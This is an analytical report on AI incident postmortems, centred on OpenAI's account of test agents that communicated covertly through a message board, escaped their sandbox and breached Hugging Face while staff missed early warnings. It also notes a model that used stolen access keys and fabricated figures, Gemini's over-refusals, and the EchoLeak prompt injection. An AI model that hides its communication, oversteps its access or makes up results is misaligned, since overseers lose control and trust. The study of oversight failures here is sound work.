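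Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already tried to correct the record in August. "To clarify, we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," he wrote in an X post quoted by WIRED, adding that the investigators' theory at the time was "wildly different" from what they knew later. His "we" cannot include everyone in security, because the 27 June responders had identified the board by name.

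WIRED asked why the employees who knew about the message board apparently did not tell Stuckey and the other executives responsible for security, but got no answer. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier, and said that continuing work would improve coordination and response. In the same article, Jake Williams, a vice president at the security firm Hunter Strategy, asked why OpenAI was not monitoring the tests closely once it had signs that agents were attacking Artifactory.

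Staff may not have passed such a finding on because OpenAI had no rule requiring it. OpenAI promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause or restart the affected work, which suggests that the old rules were missing or vague. That could explain the sighting in May, when a research team may not have known whom to tell. It explains June less well, because the people who found the message board on 27 June were handling a security alert, and responders were investigating the same server only eight days later. A search of earlier Artifactory alerts should have turned up the June investigation. Perhaps nobody searched, or perhaps the responders knew and did not think the messages worth mentioning to their superiors.

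The claim itself also calls for some caution, because it comes from the company and clears its leaders of the more serious charge that they knew the agents were cooperating and restarted the tests anyway. But the defence is also embarrassing, since it means the company's response leaders were making decisions without a fact that its own staff had discovered twice. The LessWrong commentator had understood from the Black Hat talk that the decision-makers did know about the messages. After reading the technical report, the commentator blamed the teams that had failed to pass the information on and called this "by far the biggest and most alarming" of all the failures.

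### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there yet suspected the company's own agents.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. Responders again traced the activity to ExploitGym. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By the next day, they had blocked ExploitGym from running.

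At first, this alert looked much like the one on 27 June. Both came from security monitoring and led responders to the same test, ExploitGym. In July they stopped the test before they had any evidence of a victim outside the company; OpenAI writes that nothing yet pointed to a link with Hugging Face. This shows that OpenAI could stop ExploitGym within a day on internal evidence alone, so it is unlikely that a technical obstacle prevented it from doing so three weeks earlier. The contrast with June does not prove that the staff were careless then, because the evidence of damage was worse in July, when agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

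On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is how matching evidence then led the two companies to conclude that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

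The timing was partly luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the 19 July alert, and OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The LessWrong commentary suggests that OpenAI might otherwise never have noticed. That is probably too pessimistic, because Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server and could have traced it. But OpenAI would then have heard from Hugging Face, perhaps weeks later, with the tests still running.

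OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the announcement described models that had used a great deal of computing power and found a way out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Pressure for more detail soon followed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company promised a thorough review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and a public technical report. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the investigation was continuing. The report appeared 36 days after the first announcement.

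### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI writes in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some of the missed signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The blog post, as quoted in the LessWrong commentary, has almost the same sentence but with "should have" in place of "could have".

"Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, whereas "should have" is an admission that staff ought to have responded and did not. The commentator was alarmed to find the weaker "could have" in the longer document. The spokesperson repeated that wording to WIRED, and it also appears in the headline of Metz and Stone's article.

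The wording may differ simply because different people drafted the two documents. OpenAI also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. It describes outside lawyers as key partners in its response. WIRED reports that attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence, and that Alabama's had sent it a subpoena in the week the report came out. A company in that position might well prefer "could", but that would not explain why OpenAI used "should" in the blog post. Nobody at OpenAI has publicly explained the choice.

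Both versions appeal to hindsight, which is partly fair, but the team did not need hindsight to recognise a breach in May. OpenAI itself calls the internet access that the team saw "disallowed", and the rule against it already existed. Hindsight helps only in judging how dangerous the breach was. Nobody could have known in May that notes about missing files would end in a break-in at another company, and investigators who know the outcome can easily pick the two alerts that mattered out of what may have been hundreds. A company can require staff to report breaches so that no single team has to judge the danger alone.

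The report covers human decisions only thinly. OpenAI states that the report "focuses on the technical lessons learned" and that the company is separately continuing to review how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. Near the end, OpenAI promises to look closely at the practices that shaped detection and response before the incident, and calls this work ongoing. The report therefore leaves the explanation of why staff did not stop the tests to a different review.

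A table at the end of the report shows the effect of this choice. It lists the key technical events to the minute, including the opening of the security incident on 5 July, the rebuilding of Artifactory, the alert of 19 July and the moment when responders began to stop the tests. It omits the sighting in late May, the alert of 27 June and the restart on 7 July, all of which OpenAI describes in the main text. The June alert was as technical as the July one, although OpenAI could argue that none of the three omitted events was technical. Anyone who used only the table would miss the occasions when staff let the agents' work continue and learn only about those when they intervened.

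The outside investigators did not fill this gap either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out to understand how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July, a period that begins a month after the first sighting.

OpenAI's main claim is that better monitoring technology would have made a difference. It has expanded its use of software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI writes that the current system, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the models breached Hugging Face. But staff had already received one warning more than six weeks before the break-in and another two weeks before it. On 27 June, an automated tool alerted the right people, who investigated and correctly identified the message board.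 An earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had treated the same facts as a reason to stop.

WIRED had reported earlier that the incident led OpenAI to reconsider its internal safety culture. The most valuable parts of OpenAI's report for assessing that culture are its brief admissions about May and June. OpenAI could have left them out, and few outsiders would have known.

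### Two employees' e-mails

On 29 September 2026, a month after the technical report, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the models "went rogue". They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. According to the article, executives told them that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no new security measures. The article, by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) and in the Indian newspaper DT Next.

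The warning itself is well supported because the reporters saw the messages in which the employees set out their concerns, although the public has to trust the reporters' selection. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. The evidence for the executives' answer falls somewhere in between, because the article does not make clear whether the reporters read it in an e-mail or heard about it from the employees. The article also does not name the executives. Employees told the reporters that Brockman and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved, but that does not establish who answered the e-mails.

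Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the remarks DT Next carries, he neither confirms nor denies that executives gave the answer about release dates. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have some reason to look for support elsewhere.

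Two cases involving named people outside the company lend some support to the employees' complaint that OpenAI was slow to welcome bad news about security. In July researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey replied, in messages that the reporters saw, that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' chat logs. OpenAI fixed it only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI did act in the end in both cases, and neither is evidence of what executives told the two employees.

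If the article is right, OpenAI executives read the employees' warning, replied to it and gave a reason for not acting. They therefore rejected the warning, although the headline says that OpenAI ignored its employees. The signals of May and June, by contrast, never reached the leaders responsible for incident response, according to OpenAI. There is no public evidence that anyone who saw those signals asked for the tests to stop.

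The two failures need different remedies. OpenAI can address the first by requiring staff to report certain behaviour upwards and giving someone clear authority to halt a test, which is roughly what its new response rules aim to do. Such rules would have done little for the two employees, because their concern had already reached top executives. Their case depended on how those executives weighed monitoring against a release date. The technical report does not mention the e-mails.

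It is also unclear whether the e-mails concerned the tests that led to the break-in, because the article does not say which tests the employees had in mind. It dates the e-mails only to "months before". If the employees wrote before May, they cannot have been describing the message board, which did not yet exist. The executives' reported answer fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in and became a commercial product, better than it fits the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a release date is an odd reason to hurry its tests.

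Even if the employees were writing about other tests, their general concern matched a weakness that OpenAI later acknowledged. The company had for some time used software to check its models' reasoning, but OpenAI writes that it had focused on staff using the models to write code and less on research work such as training and evaluation. It has since extended the checks to training and evaluation, and estimates that this kind of monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in. Whether the company could have closed the gap by July depends on when the employees wrote and how long the work would have taken.

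Neither OpenAI nor the Times connects the advice of 27 June or the quick restart on 7 July to pressure to release models on time. The on-call staff may have been thinking about deadlines, or they may have thought the activity was normal for a hacking test.

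## What company postmortems include, what they leave out and why

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in records that staff let the tests continue on 27 June and restarted them on 7 July, but it leaves the reasons to a separate review. One report cannot show whether OpenAI deferred them because of legal and public pressure or whether the whole industry writes postmortems this way. Accounts from Google, xAI and Anthropic allow a comparison, as do the rules for reporting model misbehaviour that OpenAI adopted in September 2026.

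### How a company produces a postmortem

AI companies publish little about how they write postmortems, but OpenAI disclosed a fair amount in the Hugging Face case. Eight days after its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added a note in which it named the security firm CrowdStrike as one of its outside advisers and said that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike's job was to validate key findings and help identify improvements to technology, policies and procedures.

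The investigators relied heavily on the records the agents had left. OpenAI writes that they reviewed the models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), actions and final answers. They searched this material with monitoring software they had adjusted to catch the kinds of behaviour already known from the incident.

| Stage | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI ran the investigation, and CrowdStrike checked key findings | Whether any investigator had taken part in the decisions under review |
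| Records | Alerts, system activity, and the agents' messages, reasoning and actions | Whether investigators read staff messages or interviewed the people who made the decisions |
| Legal review | OpenAI calls outside lawyers key partners in its response | Whether lawyers changed or removed anything in the report |
| Executives and board | The investigation went through OpenAI's safety governance process, which includes an internal advisory group and a board-level committee | What either body asked for, and who approved the final text |
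| Publication | A 37-page report and a blog post appeared on the same day | What the internal version contained, and whether the separate review will ever appear |

For a study of warnings, the biggest unknown is what the investigators learned from people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the newsletter version of the LessWrong commentary, complains that OpenAI's technical report has essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from the company's staff. OpenAI's blog post quotes the agents' reasoning and messages more than a dozen times, but neither the post nor the report quotes an employee.

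OpenAI's report also leaves out some technical evidence. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions its researchers gave the agents or answer her question about them. The report has no code, while Hugging Face's own postmortem, published four weeks earlier, included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

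The other companies disclose even less about how they prepared their postmortems. A senior vice-president signed Google's explanation, xAI posted its own through its chatbot's account, and Anthropic's 2025 postmortem names its writer and thanks several colleagues. None of the three describes a legal review. Lawyers probably read them before publication, but outsiders cannot tell what they changed, if anything.

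### Four further accounts

Google's *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* (2024) explains two failures of the company's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. It drew people of varied ethnic backgrounds where history ruled this out, as in pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and it refused some harmless requests. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

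Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google allowed pictures of people again, but he did not say how the feature had passed whatever tests it went through before its launch three weeks earlier. A few days later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, sent staff a memo, which the news site Semafor published. Its remedies included structural changes and better launch procedures as well as technical work. Google's public explanation had covered only the tuning, but its leaders evidently thought more needed repair.

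xAI explained itself on 12 July 2025, four days after its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks on X. The company traced the posts to a software update that was live for 16 hours and accidentally brought back old instructions. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Staff experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible, and concluded that they had led Grok to go along with extremist posts in order to be engaging.

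xAI did not say who had written the old instructions, who had approved the update or whether anyone had tested it. It had particular reason to address this, because two months earlier Grok had raised alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed that incident on an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions, admitted that someone had circumvented its review process, and promised extra checks. In July it did not explain why those checks had failed to stop old instructions from returning through a code update.

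Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the engineering in much more detail. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Separately, a misconfiguration on 25 August caused some models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, a code change exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and the fault sometimes corrupted the model's choice of the next word.

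Anthropic also explains why it took weeks to find the faults. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude, its model, often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change. The company rejects one organisational explanation that users had suggested, saying it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It does not discuss whether it had enough people following up complaints, or whether anyone had asked for better evaluations beforehand.

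Anthropic disclosed the 2026 test incidents in stages. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 31 August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

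A misconfigured test is a fault in the environment, but people configured it, and a check before it started might have caught the error. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI all reported such incidents months after they happened. The delay also raises the question of when staff first noticed.

### The accounts compared by level of cause

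The five levels used for the Columbia accident make it possible to compare these accounts with OpenAI's two postmortems. The marks follow these rules:

- **Explained** means that the company names a causal factor at that level and says how it contributed.
- **Mentioned** means that the company names such a factor, or promises to repair one, without saying how it contributed.
- **Absent** means that the company does neither.

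| Account | Model and software | Task and environment | Individual action | Team procedure | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini images, 2024 | Explained | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| OpenAI, sycophancy, 2025 | Explained | Mentioned | Absent | Explained | Explained |
| xAI, Grok, July 2025 | Explained | Explained | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, three faults, 2025 | Explained | Explained | Absent | Explained | Absent |
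| OpenAI, Hugging Face, 2026 | Explained | Explained | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Anthropic, test incidents, 2026 | Open | At least mentioned | Open | Open | Open |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 row stays open because a factor missing from one instalment may appear in another. In the other rows, "absent" means only that the document does not mention the factor. It does not prove that the factor was missing from the incident or that the company concealed it.

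Several marks are close calls. The sycophancy postmortem gets "explained" at the organisation level because OpenAI describes its decision to launch despite the testers' doubts, gives its reason and calls the decision wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules count here as procedure, but a reader who sees them as a leadership decision would also mark Anthropic "explained" at the organisation level. Google's mark for procedure is based only on Raghavan's promise of more testing.

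The Hugging Face row is the hardest to code. OpenAI admits in the blog post that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" contributed to the incident. This clear statement of cause is stronger than anything in the technical report, yet the company does not describe the weaknesses. It promises clearer rules on who may stop or restart a test, but it does not say who had that authority in June and July.

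All five completed rows have "explained" under model and software, while three have "absent" under organisation. OpenAI, often criticised for secrecy, is the only company in the table that mentions an organisational factor. That may reflect the severity of its incidents or the scrutiny it faced. With so few documents, the comparison is weak evidence of which company has the better safety culture.

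The sample is also limited because, in at least five of the six cases, outsiders noticed the trouble before the company explained it. Users saw Gemini's pictures, Grok's posts, ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's errors, and Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A company might handle an incident differently if nobody outside knew of it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026, and that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

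### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it would develop criteria for disclosing unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. The resulting voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, came out on 16 September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. OpenAI concedes, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", because it had often waited to combine several cases.

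An OpenAI report starts with something a model did. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a case. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express. Investigators determine what happened, what remains unknown, whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company, and whether to make it public.

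| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, perhaps involving other companies or a wider safety review | None |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have fallen under the large investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The deadlines therefore cover the simpler cases, and the company alone decides when to report on those most likely to involve serious harm. There are good reasons for this, since rushing a complex investigation can cause mistakes and victims may need time to secure their systems. But OpenAI could have set a deadline for a short interim statement and still taken longer over the full inquiry.

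According to ITPro, the published reports cover what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour, among other things. Neither ITPro nor Gulf News lists organisational causes among the contents. Investigators could choose to mention such a cause when they explain the discovery, for example by writing that a team saw the behaviour six weeks before anyone acted.

The six cases OpenAI released with the framework all concern how models behaved. In one, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up. In another, models used a software repository as a message board, much as the agents did before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI described the cases as observations from the previous six months, but one dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. In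 that case, the Indian Express reports, a model uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. The new deadlines should make such long delays rarer, provided that someone flags the behaviour and the leaders agree to pursue it.

If the framework had existed in May, any member of the team that saw the agents' message board could have flagged it to the safety and alignment teams without knowing who was in charge of security, which would have been an improvement. But under OpenAI's definition of misalignment, an employee who thinks a manager has dismissed a warning has nothing to flag unless a model has also misbehaved. The two employees who e-mailed executives about weak monitoring would have had nothing to flag, because their complaint was about safeguards.

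OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar standards and plans to work out more objective criteria with them, according to The Indian Express. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. A standard that starts from model behaviour would produce many comparable reports on that behaviour, which researchers badly need, but they would learn much less from it about company decisions.

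### What researchers would ask companies to record

The academic proposal by Ezell and colleagues has a similar gap. It classifies the 2025 sycophancy update under system factors, which cover choices in training and design, but has no category for the decision to launch the update. It classifies xAI's May 2025 incident as a problem with Grok's standing instructions, and has no category for the failure of the company's review process.

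They also recommend that companies keep logs of everything the agent received and produced, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used, so that investigators can examine them. Companies would also keep change logs for each version of a model, which would show what changed and when, and could narrow down when someone must have approved the change. None of these records would include minutes of launch meetings, objections from testers, or messages about whether to stop a test.

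Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an e-mail with hidden instructions. Using public information, they conclude that Copilot's software failed to filter the e-mail, that the attacker had placed it where Copilot would read it, and that the model may have treated the instructions as a genuine request. They then list the logs and documents that would confirm this. An investigator with all of these records could explain the leak step by step and still not know whether anyone at Microsoft had warned of it.

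Much of this is because the paper's purpose is to explain why agents fail. Ezell and colleagues say their list of factors is incomplete. An organisational level would fit above their system factors without changing the rest.

### Explanations for the missing causes

Each of the usual explanations for why postmortems leave out organisational causes implies a somewhat different pattern of gaps, so the table is a rough test of them.

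Fear of litigation probably matters most when someone has suffered serious harm. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related doctrine protects material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A published postmortem has neither protection, so plaintiffs can quote it. Allan Brooks cited OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem in his complaint. Security experts also drew legal-sounding conclusions from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published two days after the report, Jake Williams calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the attack on Artifactory "nothing short of negligence".

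Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers who lead the response to a computer break-in often restrict what investigators write down, so that opponents cannot obtain it later. Courts can order companies to disclose such findings. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach, because the bank had not shown that it would have commissioned a substantially different report without the threat of litigation.

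American evidence law also treats repairs differently from admissions. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a written analysis of what went wrong, and a company's own statement that it should have acted sooner can generally be used against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a promise of clearer decision rights to an account of how the old ones failed. The Hugging Face report follows that pattern, although no public evidence shows that lawyers caused it.

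Legal caution does not explain everything in the table. Google's pictures embarrassed the company but injured nobody, and Anthropic's three faults produced poor answers for a few weeks. Both companies faced much less legal risk than OpenAI did in 2026, yet neither company's account names an organisational factor. OpenAI's sycophancy postmortem, published within a week of the rollback, includes the bluntest admission about a decision.

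Trade secrets are a weaker explanation for the omissions, because they should lead companies to hide technology first, and these companies did roughly the opposite. Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but it describes its chips, its compiler and its method of choosing words. Secrecy may explain the instructions and code that Forlini found missing from OpenAI's report, and some details of a break-in could help other attackers. A launch deadline may also be commercially sensitive, but a company could say that a past deadline influenced a decision without revealing future plans.

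Concern for reputation probably affects which incidents a company writes about more than what it says about them. According to The Business Times, OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' activities only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In a postmortem, a technical fault is more comfortable to describe than a manager's haste. But OpenAI also volunteered the sightings of May and June, which made it look worse. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert quoted by IANS, welcomed the publication but agreed that the sightings made the company look worse.

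Engineers' habits of investigation are an explanation that fits the table better. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals. They argue that every manual rests on a model of how accidents happen, and that the causes investigators find reflect that model. Those causes then become the list of things to fix. The manuals generally told investigators to consider organisational factors, but a software team that starts from logs and code changes may have no such instruction.

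An investigation also needs a stopping rule for when to quit asking why. For a follow-up, *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), the same three researchers interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators and found that many investigations stopped at causes for which a remedy was already available. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem could be an example. Claude wrote Thai characters because engineers had misconfigured some servers, and Anthropic did not notice at once because its evaluations were not sensitive enough. The explanation ends there, at a problem engineers can fix by building better evaluations. The next question would be why the company had relied on weak evaluations, and the answer might involve priorities, staffing or the pace of releases.

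This explanation covers Google and Anthropic in 2025, where the legal explanation is weak, and it does not require any intent to conceal. It fits the Hugging Face report less well, because OpenAI had identified the handling of alerts as a subject for review and assigned it to separate work. Legal caution, lack of time or a wish to keep the subject private may explain why OpenAI handled it separately.

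Company postmortems say almost nothing about individuals, as blameless practice intends, but they also leave out much about the organisation. Blameless practice is meant to move attention from people to systems, so it should lead companies to write more about the organisation. Nothing in Google's handbook prevents a company from writing that a deadline was too tight or that nobody had clear authority to stop a test.

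Identifying people by role instead of name protects senior staff less well, because "an engineer" could be any of hundreds of people, while "the executive who approved the launch" may identify one person to every colleague. Writers who want to protect individuals may then remove the decision along with the name. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI identifies the on-call staff, who are probably fairly junior, by role, but does not do the same for whoever approved the restart.

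The evidence tentatively suggests that engineers' methods are the most common reason for these omissions, and that legal caution is an important additional reason in the most serious cases. An internal draft with an organisational section that the published version left out would change this judgement, but no such draft is public.

### The case for technical postmortems

A serious argument for writing postmortems this way is that other people can test a technical cause. xAI could change Grok's instructions and see how its answers changed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. But nobody can rerun a launch meeting with a later deadline to see whether the managers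 would have decided differently. Claims about organisational causes depend more on memory and judgement, and hindsight bias can distort both.

Companies can also publish and fix technical causes faster than organisational ones. xAI explained Grok's posts in four days, while the Columbia board, which also investigated NASA's management, took almost seven months. Users need to know much sooner than that whether a faulty product is safe, and a company that waited for a full organisational inquiry before publishing would leave other developers exposed to the same fault.

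Naming decision-makers could also make the next investigation harder. An on-call engineer who expected newspapers to publish her advice might put less in writing or recommend stopping every test to protect herself. Staff who fear for their jobs have good reason to tell investigators only what the logs already show. Outsiders who call for names often ignore this drawback, which matters to a company that depends on employees reporting problems early.

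The argument about speed supports publishing in two stages, with the technical findings first. OpenAI partly did this by separating its review of response procedures from the technical report. It says the continuing work will inform further improvements, but it doesn't give a date for the findings or promise to publish them in either document, so they may be omitted rather than just delayed.

The argument about candour is a strong reason not to name people, but a weaker reason not to describe decisions by role. A company can state which role had the authority to restart a test, what information that person had and when they made the decision, while leaving the analysis of causes for later. Most of this is on record, so it is no harder to verify than a server log. OpenAI's table of key technical events could have included a line for the restart on 7 July, giving the role of the person who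 approved it.

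## Staff warnings before product launches

Most of what outsiders know about staff warnings before a launch comes from leaked messages, employees' letters and documents that plaintiffs have obtained through the courts, rather than from postmortems. Four cases are documented well enough to compare. In each, staff described a specific harm a product could cause, and the company launched the product anyway or kept it available.

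| Product | Concern | Who raised it, and to whom | Response | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's image editing, 2025 | Users could make sexual images of children and celebrities | Safety teams at X, to management | No known answer | Two anonymous sources |
| Microsoft's Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Harmless requests produced violent or sexual images | An engineer, to the Office of Responsible AI and product executives | Referral to internal reporting channels | His signed letter, and journalists' repeat of his tests |
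| Google's Bard, 2023 | False and dangerous answers | Reviewers, to the head of AI governance | Partial fix: an "experimental" launch with extra safeguards | Internal messages, and a statement from the official concerned |
| Meta's AI companions | Sexual conversations involving minors | Safety staff and other employees, to AI product leaders | Explicit refusal of parental controls | Internal messages in a court file |

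### No known answer at X

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns. Anyone with an account could use them to alter photographs of real people. Users were soon editing photographs of women to make them appear undressed and in sexual poses.

Two people told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, for the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management about the AI tools. The teams said in meetings and messages that the tools could let users make potentially illegal sexual images of children or celebrities.

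Part of the problem was that X typically found child abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, and a picture Grok had just altered would not be in it. Staff could work this out without running any test. There was also a public sign in June 2025, when a post on X about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views. One person who worked with the image generator had often seen such requests since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time.

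X's safety teams also struggled to find out which team to contact at xAI. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Its main job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so sexual images may have fallen outside its work. Three of the senior people who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving. CNN reported, citing a single source, that Musk had internally resisted guardrails for Grok.

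The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that in the 11 days from 29 December, Grok produced 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", as The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* records. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and suggested that hostile prompts could sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. "Lapse" suggests a safeguard that failed for a moment. If the Post's sources are right, X had no adequate safeguard against a danger its staff had already described.

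The companies responded to the scandal by limiting image generation to paying users, then said they would block sexualised pictures of real people where the law forbids them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the Grok app. Nine Reuters journalists also tested Grok after X announced its curbs. The public account had become more restrained, but the chatbot still produced such images, even when the journalists told it the people shown were vulnerable or would feel humiliated. xAI has since advertised new safety jobs.

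In its subheading, the Post accuses xAI of ignoring internal warnings, but the evidence does not prove this. X and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions, and people who give a warning do not always hear what managers do with it. Management may have discussed the danger and accepted it. The evidence for the warnings comes from two anonymous people whose accounts agree. That is fairly weak by the standards set out earlier, although the reporters obtained documents on other parts of the story.

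### Referral at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing Copilot Designer in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The tool generates images from text prompts and is based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Jones found that it could add violent or sexual content the user had not asked for. He reported his findings to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the product.

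Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* recounts the events as Jones described them to CNBC. He warned Microsoft in December, and it refused to take the tool down. In January he described his concerns in a LinkedIn post, which he removed when Microsoft's lawyers asked him to, and wrote to US senators. On 6 March 2024 he sent letters to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

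In his letter to Khan, quoted in ABC 17 News' *Microsoft employee*, he blamed "systemic issues" in the tool and criticised Microsoft for marketing it as safe, including for children. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it from public use until it had better safeguards.

Microsoft said it had recommended that Jones use the company's "robust internal reporting channels", according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024). But Jones had already reported to the office responsible for AI safeguards and to the people who ran the product. Microsoft may have meant another channel with more power to act. If so, Jones had spent three months talking to people who could not or would not settle the matter, and nobody had effectively passed his complaint on.

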